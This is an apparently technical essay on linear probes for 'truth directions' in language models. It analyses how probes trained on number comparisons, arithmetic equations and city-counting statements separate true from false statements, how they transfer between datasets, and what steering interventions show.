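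A linear classifier can compare numbers if it scores pairs of neighbouring words. Adding up scores for individual words isn't enough, because "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" contain the same words. Pairs distinguish the two sentences because "one is" can occur only if the first number ends in "one", and "than seventy" only if the second number begins with "seventy".

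As an illustration, suppose that the classifier treats "sixty" and "one" as separate words and has learned the following weights. (I chose round numbers to make the sum easy to follow; Garg's classifier would have learned different ones.)

| Piece of text | Weight |
|---|---|
| sixty | +60 |
| seventy | +70 |
| than seventy | −140 |
| one | −1 |
| four | −4 |
| one is | +2 |

The total for "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is 60 + 70 − 140 − 1 − 4 + 2 = −13, which is 61 − 74. The total is negative, so the classifier labels the statement false. Swapping the numbers changes the pairs to "than sixty", with a weight of −120, and "four is", with a weight of +8. The total is then 60 + 70 − 120 − 1 − 4 + 8 = 13, so the classifier labels the statement true.

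The same scheme works for the whole set. It needs a value for each of the five tens words and nine units words, and there are well over a thousand labelled statements to learn them from. The values only have to put the numbers in the right order.

The baseline has learned a correct way to compare these numbers from correct labels. A probe could learn to do the same from its own training labels, even if the activations contained only the identity and order of the two number words, in a form that a linear probe can use. High accuracy within one comparison set therefore doesn't show that the model represents truth, or even that it has compared the numbers.

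Holding back a random sample of the statements for testing doesn't help much. The sets contain every ordered pair, so if researchers hold back a fifth, about four in five of the test statements have their reversed versions in the training data. Holding back every statement that contains "sixty-seven" would be stricter, but a text-only classifier could still learn values for "sixty" and "seven" from other numbers. A better test would hold back every number ending in "seven", because the classifier would then have no value for that word, whereas a language model has already learned where seven comes in the order.

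Some evidence suggests that LLaMA-13B compares the numbers itself. In the data explorer, statements about close numbers were as well separated as the others, which an additive score can't achieve. Whatever values an additive classifier gives to 51, 75 and 99, its score for 99 against 51 must equal its score for 99 against 75 plus its score for 75 against 51, so the wide comparison must score further from zero than either of the closer ones. If LLaMA-13B separates wide and close comparisons about equally well, it has probably combined the two numbers before the end of the statement.

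This is based on how a plot for one model looks, but *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also gives some support for it. In that paper, probes trained to detect which of two numbers is bigger generally did better than estimating each number from the activations and comparing the estimates. Neither result shows whether the model represents the truth of the statement in addition to the order of the numbers.

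### From "larger" to "smaller"

Training on one comparison set and testing on the other separates truth from "the first number is bigger". Garg lists the text-only baseline's accuracy on this test alongside the accuracy Marks and Tegmark published for their mass-mean probes. The table also includes the corresponding test for cities.

| Training set | Test set | Text-only baseline | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
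|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The baseline scores 0.00 on smaller-than statements, getting every one wrong. It learned to answer "true" when the first number is bigger, and nothing in its training data showed that "smaller" reverses the answer. A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 0.50, so 0.00 suggests that the baseline learned the order of the numbers perfectly.

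The 13B probe does almost as badly, with an accuracy of 0.07. In the simple model above, its average score for a smaller-than statement is proportional to $t\,(|v|^2 - |u|^2)$, which has the wrong sign whenever $u$ is longer than $v$. We would expect such a low accuracy if the probe mostly detects that the first number is bigger. This probe therefore relies on something other than truth, but LLaMA-2-13B may still represent truth for comparisons.

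The 70B result is more puzzling. If the two sets separate along a common direction, a probe trained on one should do well on the other, but its accuracy is 0.55, barely better than guessing. Perhaps truth and "the first number is bigger" are about equally strong in this model and nearly cancel out. The plain mass-mean probe also doesn't correct for other features that vary widely, such as the sizes of the numbers, and these could obscure a real truth signal. A badly placed cut-off would lower the accuracy too, although Marks and Tegmark reduce that risk by centring their data. The AUROC would help to show whether the cut-off is the problem.

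The results for cities should also make us cautious about the idea that larger models represent truth more abstractly. A larger model seems to help when "smaller" replaces "larger", but not when "not" is added to the statement. On negated cities, the smaller model's probe does much better than the 70B model's, which scores close to the baseline. The baseline is below chance because it memorised pairs of cities and countries whose labels are reversed in the negated set.

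### Combining the two sets

When researchers pool the two comparison sets, neither the order of the numbers nor the word "larger" or "smaller" predicts truth on its own. Half of the statements whose first number is bigger are true, and so are half of those that contain "larger". A classifier has to use both the order and the word to judge a statement.

A linear classifier can't separate true comparisons from false ones if an activation separately represents which number is bigger and whether the statement says "larger" or "smaller". "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" are both true, but they differ in both respects. Suppose a classifier adds a fixed amount to its score if the first number is bigger and subtracts it otherwise, then adds a second amount for "larger" and subtracts it for "smaller". The two statements get opposite scores, so the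 classifier gets one of them wrong. The same goes for the two false statements, which limits accuracy to 50%. Adding a constant to the score could raise this to 75%, since the classifier could then get three of the four kinds of statement right, but Marks and Tegmark's probes don't have one.

A linear probe that does well on held-out statements from the pooled sets must therefore use a feature that already combines the numbers' order with the relation word. This feature could represent general truth or a property specific to comparisons. The model might also produce it as a by-product of its non-linear layers and never use it. Even so, accuracy on the pooled sets is more informative than accuracy on either set alone.

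Pooling also improves the direction of a mass-mean probe. In the simple model, half of the true statements have a bigger first number and half have a smaller one, so $u$ cancels out of their average. It also cancels for the false statements, so the difference between the two averages is $2v$, the direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark found that training on both comparison sets gave better average accuracy on their other sets than training on the larger-than set alone.

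Marks and Tegmark's causal interventions fit this explanation less well. They added the directions found by their probes to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged Spanish translations. The direction from the pooled comparisons changed the model's answers less than the direction from the larger-than set, although the pooled probe classified the translations more accurately. If pooling only removed a misleading feature, we would expect both accuracy and the effect on the model's answers to improve. Marks and Tegmark found the result surprising and had no explanation for it.

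Garg also trained the text-only baseline on the pooled sets, but reports its accuracy only on Spanish translations, where it scored 0.49, and not on held-out comparisons from the pooled sets. The linear version should do badly on those comparisons, because none of the pieces of text it uses is long enough to include part of a number and part of the word "larger" or "smaller". The decision trees and the neural network can combine several pieces, so they might do well. If a linear probe did much better than the linear baseline on these statements, that would be good evidence that the model had already combined the order of the numbers with the meaning of the relation word.

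## Arithmetic equations and counting statements

An equation must meet a stricter condition to be true than a number comparison. The truth of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" depends only on the sign of the first number minus the second. "37 + 15 = 52" is true only if the difference between the stated result and the correct one is zero, and a false result can be too high or too low.

If an activation contained only the stated result minus the real one, a linear probe would score true equations in the middle and false ones on both sides, so no cut-off could separate them. If errors in both directions were equally common, the AUROC would be about 0.5. A classifier that adds up scores for pieces of text would have the same problem, although it could compare number words almost perfectly. So if a linear probe can separate true equations from false ones, the model has probably already worked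 out, at least roughly, whether the two results match.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues probe models on equations and on statements about cities that increase in difficulty. Some of the city statements take several steps to evaluate but require no calculation with given numbers beyond checking a count.

### The equation sets and the city tasks

Each of the three equation sets contains 1,000 examples, half of them true. The equations have one, two or three operations. Poulis and colleagues drew the numbers at random from 1 to 99 and used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, allowing division only when it gave a whole number. To make a false equation, they shifted the correct result up or down by a random amount from 1 to 10, so that the mistake wouldn't be obvious.

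The first three of the six city tasks use single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", and the other three involve counting. For the task that lists five cities, Poulis and colleagues picked a country at random and counted how many of the cities are in it. They wrote a true statement with that number and a false one with a different number, and balanced the stated numbers across the set. The hardest task lists six cities and gives counts for two countries, and the statement is true only if both counts are right.

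They tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. For each task and layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on the final-token activations from 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest. In the basic setting, the model reads the statement with no instruction to judge it.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the probe's training and test statements come from the same task.

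| Task | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One city fact | 1,594 | Clear separation |
| One negated city fact | 1,594 | Clear separation |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 1,594 | Clear separation |
| Count over two cities | 2,000 | AUROC about 1.0 |
| Count over five cities | 2,000 | AUROC about 0.82 |
| Two counts over six cities | 2,000 | Almost no visible separation at layer 25 |
| Equation with one operation | 1,000 | Separation in the later layers |
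| Equation with two operations | 1,000 | True and false mostly mixed at layer 25 |
| Equation with three operations | 1,000 | True and false mostly mixed at layer 25 |

An appendix to the paper gives a lower figure for the five-city count, about 0.75. By either figure, the probe does better than chance, but it ranks a random false statement above a random true one about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

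The entries for layer 25 come from two-dimensional plots. One axis is the probe's direction, and the other is the direction along which the activations vary most after the probe's direction is removed. These plots should show the probe's separation of true and false statements as clearly as any two-dimensional plot can, so heavy mixing suggests that the probe separates them poorly.

### Where truth becomes readable

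In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes can tell true city facts from false ones in the early layers. The signal for one-operation equations strengthens gradually into the late layers. Counting statements about more than two cities also become readable late, but never as readable as the simple city facts.

But the early signal for facts is partly misleading. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along a general truth direction and how much lies along a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not". The second direction dominates in the early layers. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had used, each accounts for about a third of that variance. The general direction is ahead by layer 16. An early probe trained on plain city facts may therefore be reading something that matches truth only in statements without "not", such as how closely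 a city and a country are associated. Facts still become readable in earlier layers than equations, but the gap is smaller than the first readable layer for facts suggests.

The difference in depth creates a practical problem, because researchers often choose one layer and use it for everything. A common way to choose is to find the layer that maximises

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{true}} + D_{\text{false}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{false}}}$$

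where $D_{\text{true}}$ is the squared distance from the average activation of the true statements to the average of all statements, $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance among the true statements, and $D_{\text{false}}$ and $V_{\text{false}}$ are the same quantities for the false ones. The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart compared with the spread around them. Poulis and colleagues found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks. Researchers who chose a layer using city statements and then tested equations there might conclude that the model has no truth direction for arithmetic, when the direction only appears later.

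Truth is also much less prominent in the activations for equations than in those for city facts. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounts for 17.01% of the variance in the activations for city facts, but only 1.01% for one-operation equations. A PCA plot would probably separate true statements from false ones for the city facts but not for the equations.

The 8B model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so if they varied equally in every direction, each direction would account for about 0.02% of the variance. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in its data from Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. If the 8B model is similar, a typical direction among those that matter accounts for about 1% of the variance, close to the 1.01% for truth in equations. Truth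 would then be an ordinary feature of equations but an exceptionally strong feature of city statements.

Some of this difference may come from the statements themselves. City facts repeat one sentence with two words changed, while equations vary in their operator and the size of their numbers, with products from 1 to 9,801. That adds variance unrelated to truth, so truth would account for a smaller share of the variance even if the distance between true and false equations stayed the same.

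Late emergence also appears in a model from another family. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained linear probes to read the raw sum and the carry from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and accuracy passed 80% at around layer 24. The paper also used the logit lens, which applies the model's last output step to activations from earlier layers to see which token they would produce, but found nothing meaningful until layer 30. These probes read the parts of a sum, not the truth of a finished equation. But a model that calculates must find the real result before comparing it with the stated one, so we expect the truth of an equation to become readable late as well.

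### From two cities to three

City facts and equations differ in both the source of their inputs and the number of steps, and counting tasks help separate the effects of these two differences. The only inputs needed to judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" are recalled facts about the cities, and probes easily detect whether such facts are true when each is stated separately. If recall were enough to make truth easy to detect, probes should have little trouble with statements that count five cities.

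Poulis and colleagues made versions of the task with three and four cities to find where performance starts to drop. The AUROC is near 1.0 with two cities and drops with three. Adding a fourth and a fifth makes very little further difference.

The high score with two cities could mean that the model counts to two or that it just reads "exactly 2" as "both". Poulis and colleagues take the drop with three cities as a sign that counting itself causes the difficulty.

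The word "exactly" could also explain the sudden drop at three cities. The model might add up a signal for each German city but never compare the total with the number in the statement. A single cut-off would then be enough for "exactly 2" of two cities, because the statement is true if the total is 2 and false if it is lower. With three cities, "exactly 2" is true if the total is 2 but false if it is 1 or 3. The true statements then fall between the false ones, as they did for equations, and a linear probe can't separate them using the total alone. The drop would therefore occur even in a model that could count much further.

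Researchers could test this by replacing "exactly 2" with "at least 2", so that a single cut-off on the total would work for a list of any length. If the scores recovered, the problem would be the comparison with a stated number, which exact counts share with equations. If they stayed low, the problem would more likely be the counting.

Word order may matter too. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so working out the sum after "37 + 15 =" helps it predict what comes next. In the counting statements, the number comes before the list, so the model never has to predict a total from the list. Moving the number to the end ("Of Athens, Paris and Munich, the number in Germany is 1") would make the two tasks more alike.

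Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder statements are also longer, which could make them harder to probe regardless of the number of steps. Length is unlikely to be the main cause for the city tasks, because the probe does far better on their 21-word example of two facts joined by "and" than on their 14-word example with five cities. Length is harder to rule out for equations, where it rises with the number of operations.

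Calculation with given numbers is unlikely to be the only reason for the weak truth signal in multi-step equations, because the signal is also weak for five-city counts, which depend almost entirely on recalled facts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions mostly work when a model can judge a statement by retrieving facts, and become unreliable when it has to compute intermediate results and keep track of them. One-operation equations are a partial exception, since a probe can still separate true ones from false ones in the later layers.

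### The last digit of a false equation

A model can score high on one-operation equations without calculating the whole answer. For example, shifting the result of 37 + 15 = 52 by 1 to 10 in either direction gives twenty possible false results, from 42 to 51 and from 53 to 62. Only 42 and 62 end in 2, so a model that added 7 and 5 and checked only whether the result ended in 2 would reject the other eighteen.

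The same is true of any sum or product above 10, because only a shift of exactly 10 preserves the last digit. If all twenty shifts are equally likely, the check accepts every true equation and rejects 90% of the false ones. On a balanced set, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.00) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90) = 0.95$$

The AUROC is also 0.95, counting ties as half. This figure is calculated from the published description of how the sets were built, and it does not measure how Llama or Gemma judges equations.

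Even a model that only knew whether a sum or product should be even would score 75%, because ten of the twenty shifts change an even result to an odd one or the reverse. Checking the last digit is less accurate for division. For 52 / 4, the result could end in 3 or 8, because 3 × 4 and 8 × 4 both end in 2. Four of the twenty false results pass this check, which reduces its accuracy to 90%.

Keeping false results close to the true one prevents another shortcut, guessing by size. Someone who estimates 47 × 83 as about 4,000 can't tell whether the answer is 3,901 or 3,894. But they can still rule out 3,894 by its last digit, which must be 1 because 7 × 3 = 21.

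Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, deliberately use the same property to study how models respond to wrong answers from a calculator. In their example, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A last-digit check rejects 138 but not 137, although both are wrong by almost the same amount. The check is as effective with two operations as with one, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7.

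This makes the poor separation of the longer equations more striking. A model could judge most of the equations without division correctly by following the last digits through each operation. Llama-3.1-8B apparently either doesn't do this reliably or doesn't store the result at the final token in a form that a linear probe can use.

The simplest remedy would be to shift every false result by a multiple of 10, so that the last digit is always correct. Researchers could also report the score separately for the existing equations with a shift of 10, but in a test set of 300 equations, about 150 are false, and we would expect only about 15 of those to have the right last digit.

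*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* proposes making equations false by changing the operator instead of the result, so that "2 + 2 = 4" becomes "2 − 2 = 4". The paper argues that a wrong result can turn the task into completing a memorised string, whereas a changed operator alters the operation but leaves the text almost the same. The operator is in the middle of the equation, so a probe at the full stop can detect the change only if the model has carried information about it forward. The paper lists this as a future test and reports no results.

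This method also allows a shortcut. It turns 37 + 15 = 52 into "37 − 15 = 52", which a model could reject without calculating 37 − 15, because subtracting a positive number can't make 37 larger. A set that included both changed operators and wrong results with the correct last digit would be harder to pass with a single shortcut.

### Whether the models can do the tasks

Poulis and colleagues did not measure how well the models answered the questions. A low probe score could therefore mean that the model couldn't count the German cities, or that it could count them but didn't represent the statement's truth along a single direction at the final token. The model might also have counted correctly if asked, since instructions to judge a statement change when and how its truth appears in the activations.

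A model's lack of knowledge can lower a probe's score even when the task is pure recall. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could complete by itself, but only 0.792 on 250 pairs from a harder collection. The model had correctly completed 32% of a sample of 200 prompts from that collection. A score of about 0.8 for the five-city count might likewise reflect a model that often gets the count wrong. The paper recommends testing whether a model can do the sums before examining its activations, and predicts that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters will manage little beyond single-digit arithmetic.

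The length of the list alone probably doesn't prevent a model of this size from counting correctly. *The Position Curse* (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models how many items were in sequences of up to 20. The 2B model was right 78% of the time, the 4B model 96% and the 9B model 100%. These models are newer than the ones Poulis and colleagues used, and they had to count every item, whereas the city task requires a model to decide which items qualify and count only those.

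Counting accuracy also seems to depend on what is being counted. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that models' accuracy varied between lists that differed only in the kind of item to be counted. A model that counts one kind of item well may therefore count cities less well.

*WMIP* (2026) found that models have more difficulty accumulating information than keeping a single value. Across 18 models, accuracy was 90.0% on questions about directly assigned values, such as a colour or location, and 54.1% on questions that required maintaining a set or a count. The lowest score was 34.1%, for counting meetings. The two groups also differed in the number of things involved and sometimes in the permitted answer length, so accumulation may not account for the whole gap.

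Reading only the final token is a further limitation, because the model might store a total at the last city, or the result of a sum at the equals sign, without carrying it to the end. Punctuation can also affect the results. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared sentences with and without a final full stop. Without one, the last token was the answer itself, and the average AUROC before the first layer was 0.534 instead of 0.500. The advantage of a full linear probe over a single direction also fell from 0.094 to 0.016, because the identity of the answer word had mixed with the truth signal. The same problem can arise with equations, since an activation at "52" contains information about the number itself as well as whether it is correct.

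### Counting and truth in larger models

The drop on harder counts appears in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, but the largest has about 9 billion weights and none is a reasoning model (one trained to write out its working before it answers). Evidence from larger models covers parts of the problem.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Five items is well below the median. But changing the symbol or the separator changed a model's capacity several-fold. One leading model could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs.

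They also probed six open-weight models with 20 billion to 120 billion weights. A linear readout at the end of the prompt could recover the count at every depth they tested. In the early layers, it gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, this accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

This is nearly the opposite of the late signal in the city task, but the two studies measure different things. Dai and Fan's readout recovers a number, and their items require no recall. To judge "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany", a model must also recall which cities are in Germany and compare the total with 2. A large model could have a readable total early on but no readable truth value for the statement until much later.

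The closest evidence about truth itself in a larger model comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Its probes on layer 33 activations of Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC above 0.95 within each of five types of truth, including logical truth. But none of its datasets consists of sums or counts, so we can't tell from these scores whether a 70B model would also show a drop at the third city or the second operation.

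## Whether computed and recalled truths share a direction

In the same model, one linear probe can separate true statements about cities from false ones, and another can do the same for number comparisons or one-operation equations. Their directions could be called the same if the angle between them is small, if a probe trained on one set of statements works on the other, or if moving activations along either direction has the same effect on the model's answers. Two probes can meet some of these criteria but not others, even in a very simple case.

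### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. For recalled statements, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second number is unrelated to truth and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. True computed statements are all at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3).

The mass-mean direction is (2, 0) for the facts and (2, 6) for the computed statements. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.32, so they are about 72 degrees apart.

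The probe trained on facts uses only the first number, so it classifies every computed statement correctly. The probe trained on computed statements gives a true fact the score 2 + 6e, where e is the fact's second number. This score is positive only if e is above −1/3, so the probe classifies about 63% of true facts correctly and, by symmetry, about 63% of false ones.

So transfer is perfect one way and poor the other way, although the angle is the same both ways. For mass-mean probes, when the data are centred and the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread,

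$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_{\text{train}} \cdot \theta_{\text{test}}}{2s}\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{train}}$ and $\theta_{\text{test}}$ are the mass-mean directions of the two sets, $s$ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores among test statements with the same label, and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The product on top is 4 in both cases. What differs is the noise along the probe's direction in the test set: $s$ is 6 when we test on facts and zero when we test on computed statements. A probe can therefore fail on a new set because that set is noisy in the wrong place, even if the two kinds of truth have something in common.

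The effect on the model's answers depends on which numbers the model uses. If it answers "true" whenever the first number is positive, adding either (2, 0) or (2, 6) to a false fact changes the answer to "true". Adding (2, 0) to the false computed statement at (−1, −3) moves it to (1, −3), and the fact-trained probe then classifies it as true. But if the model judges computed statements by the second number, it still answers "false".

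Cosines are also hard to interpret without knowing how many dimensions the activations vary in. In a 5,120-dimensional space, the cosine between unrelated directions has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a value of 0.32 would be strong evidence that two directions have something in common. If the activations vary in only about 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and 0.32 is much weaker evidence.

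*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* deals with this by weighting the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

The Mahalanobis cosine gives very little weight to directions in which the test activations hardly vary. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, it predicted a probe's AUROC on the other dataset almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56).

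In the two-dimensional example, the weighted cosine is 1 if we test on computed statements and 0.32 if we test on facts, so it captures the asymmetry. It does this because it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe was trained on the same kind of statement as the test set and gets nearly everything right, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must do well too. The weighted cosine is therefore closer to a restatement of transfer than to an independent explanation of it.

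### From transfer to a shared feature

Most of the case for a common truth direction rests on transfer. For number statements and recalled facts, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A probe trained on number comparisons can tell true Spanish translations from false ones.
2. The wording of the statements can't explain this, so the probe must use something that the model itself contributes.
3. Whatever the probe uses goes along with truth in both sets.
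4. Only truth goes along with truth in both sets.
5. So the model represents the truth of comparisons and of translations with the same feature.

There is good evidence that probes transfer from number comparisons to translations. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the larger-than and smaller-than sets together and tested them on translations. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy was above 95% with all three of their methods: logistic regression, mass-mean probing and contrast-consistent search. The mass-mean probes reached 97% in both models, or about 343 of the 354 translations.

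Wording doesn't explain this result. The text-only baseline in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained and tested on the same sets as the probes, scored 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.55. The probes covered 94% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. The baseline was very unlikely to do well, though, because sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" have almost no words in common, so a text-only classifier has almost nothing to carry over from one set to the other.

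The argument is weakest in its claim that only truth would work in both sets. The text's probability would also work very well for translations, where it is closely correlated with truth. To test this, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that is neither true nor false, in which the last token was either the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. These probes were accurate on translations but did worse than chance on sets where likely text tends to be false.

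High accuracy on translations doesn't by itself rule out that the probe tracks likelihood instead of truth, but the training data make this improbable. True comparisons are about as likely as false ones, so likelihood wouldn't help a probe tell them apart. Neither would close association or "accurate factual recall", two other features that Marks and Tegmark considered. The probe could still be tracking common belief, a possibility that remains throughout their suite.

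Even if the feature is truth, the conclusion is slightly too strong. A mass-mean direction contains every feature that differs on average between the true and false training statements. For the probe to work on translations, at least one of those features must also separate true translations from false ones, but the others may be specific to numbers. In the two-dimensional example, the second axis is a number-specific feature of the computed statements, and it makes up most of their direction.

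Transfer therefore supports a shared component rather than a fully shared direction. This component works strikingly well between two sets with so little in common. The probes did about as well when the training and test statements were both recalled facts. Probes trained on plain and negated cities scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations in the two models.

### Changing the model's answers with a number direction

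A probe can find a component that the model never uses. To test whether models use the directions their probes found, Marks and Tegmark gave each model a prompt with two labelled translations and a third to label. While the model processed the prompt, they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third translation if it was false, or subtracted the direction if it was true. They had scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false training statement to its score for the average true one.

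They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect. Let $D$ be the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE", averaged over a group of statements. For false statements,

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

and the formula for true statements swaps the two groups. For example, if $D$ is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels the real true ones. The effect is an average of probabilities, so 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the answers changed.

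The table gives the effects of the mass-mean directions. The test statements are always translations.

| Training set | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
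| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from "larger than" statements changed the models' judgements of Spanish words about as much as one learned from statements about cities. In the 70B model, the "larger than" direction had a somewhat larger effect. This is hard to explain if computed and recalled truths have nothing in common.

The fourth row shows the puzzle from the section on number comparisons. In the 13B model, pooling the two sets made the probe more accurate but cut the effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. In the simple model from that section, the larger-than direction is $2(v + u)$ and the pooled direction is $2v$, where $v$ stands for truth and $u$ for "the first number is bigger". Both contain the same amount of $v$. If $v$ alone affected the answers, pooling would not have changed the effects, so $u$, or something that comes with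 it, must itself push the model towards "TRUE".

One candidate is the direction along which true and false statements swap sides when they contain "not". If LLaMA-2-13B handles "smaller" a bit like "not larger", $u$ would partly consist of this direction. None of the translations in the test contain "not", so moving along it would shift them in the intended direction, and pooling would remove that benefit. But the same reasoning predicts that adding negated cities would weaken the direction learned from cities, and the effects instead rose from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97.

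The size of the shift may matter more. The 13B probe's failure on smaller-than statements suggested that $u$ is longer than $v$ in this model, so pooling would shorten the shift considerably. For example, if $u$ is three times as long as $v$, the pooled shift is less than a third as long as the original.

A large shift can change answers even if its direction represents truth poorly, as the row for likely and unlikely text suggests. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why that direction had such strong effects. Their comparison does not include a random direction of the same length, which would have shown how much of the 0.71 comes from the size of the shift alone.

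The 70B results are better evidence. Pooling the comparisons left the effects almost unchanged, at 0.66 and 1.03, so whatever went wrong in the smaller model didn't recur. Turning true statements into false ones also separates the truth directions from likelihood much more clearly there: the four truth directions have effects between 0.89 and 1.03, compared with 0.27. (Marks and Tegmark's list of open questions says that the mass-mean probe trained on cities and negated cities did poorly in the 70B model. That is hard to square with effects of 0.81 and 0.95.)

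In the 13B model, the choice of probe made a big difference in the effects. Logistic regression classified translations about as accurately as mass-mean probing, but its larger-than direction had effects of only 0.28 and 0.27, and its pooled direction had effects of only 0.07 and 0.13.

The example that introduced the mass-mean probe suggests a possible reason for the gap between the methods. In that example, truth shifts activations along (1, 0), but logistic regression finds (1, −1). Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, the logistic regression shift is (1, −1) and the mass-mean shift is (2, 0), so the logistic regression shift moves an activation only half as far along the axis that represents truth. In the 70B model the gap nearly closed, and the pooled logistic regression direction had effects of 0.54 and 1.02.

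All of these interventions apply a direction learned from statements about numbers while the model judges factual statements. To claim an equal causal effect, we would also need to add a direction learned from statements about cities while the model judges "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and see whether its answer changes. In the two-dimensional example, an intervention could succeed on facts and fail on computed statements.

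### From equations to facts

Comparing two number words takes little calculation. Poulis and colleagues tried the same kind of transfer with equations. They trained probes on sets of one-, two- and three-operation equations and tested them on city facts. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined city facts.

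An AUROC of 0.96 is a little less impressive than Marks and Tegmark's 97% accuracy, because AUROC doesn't require a good cut-off between "true" and "false". If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, it would correspond to an accuracy of about 89% with the best cut-off. That is still high for a probe trained only on sums, differences, products and quotients.

Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to the facts. They had less signal to learn from, since their direction accounts for 0.67% of the variance in the activations for those equations. The corresponding figure is 0.49% for three-operation equations and between 13% and 30% for the three kinds of city fact.

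Probes also transferred poorly between hard statements of the same kind. A probe trained on two-operation equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation ones, and the probe trained on one-operation equations did worse with each added operation. On the city tasks, a probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, although one trained on the five-city counts reached 0.82.

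A probe transferred from given numbers to remembered cities with little loss, but failed to transfer from two remembered cities to five. If computed and recalled truths had separate directions, we would expect the opposite. The number of steps seems to matter more here than where the inputs come from. The two-city count may involve no real counting, but that would not explain the failure between equations with two and three operations.

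Poulis and colleagues argue that the failure on five cities can't come from an inability to do the task, because the score of 0.82 shows that the truth of those statements is readable. That seems right, but the model may still miscount often enough to lower every probe's score.

### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

In the experiments above, Llama-3.1-8B was given each statement alone. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the final colon. In other versions, the question was whether the statement was true or false, or whether the model was able to evaluate it.

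With these instructions, probes trained on one-operation equations transferred to the city facts with an average AUROC of 1.0. Probes trained on two-operation equations, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. Those trained on three-operation equations also improved, except with "Is the following correct?", where the probe scored only 0.59 even on three-operation equations.

The accuracy formula explains the result for two operations. A probe can learn a good direction from statements it separates badly, because a large and varied training set can average out much of the noise and leave a usable difference of means. The probe then does poorly on noisy equations and well on city facts, where the difference between true and false statements is much larger relative to the noise.

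The instructions also changed the directions. For plain, negated and joined city facts, the direction learned with "Is the following correct?" was almost at right angles to the one learned without it. At some layers, probes trained on plain or negated city facts without the question did much worse when the question was added. Probes trained on equations lost only some of their accuracy. Directions learned with different instructions were closely aligned, even when one instruction asked for "True" or "False" and another for "Yes" or "No".

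The same sentence about Paris can have two nearly perpendicular truth directions, depending on what surrounds it, so any general statement about a single direction of recalled truth is doubtful.

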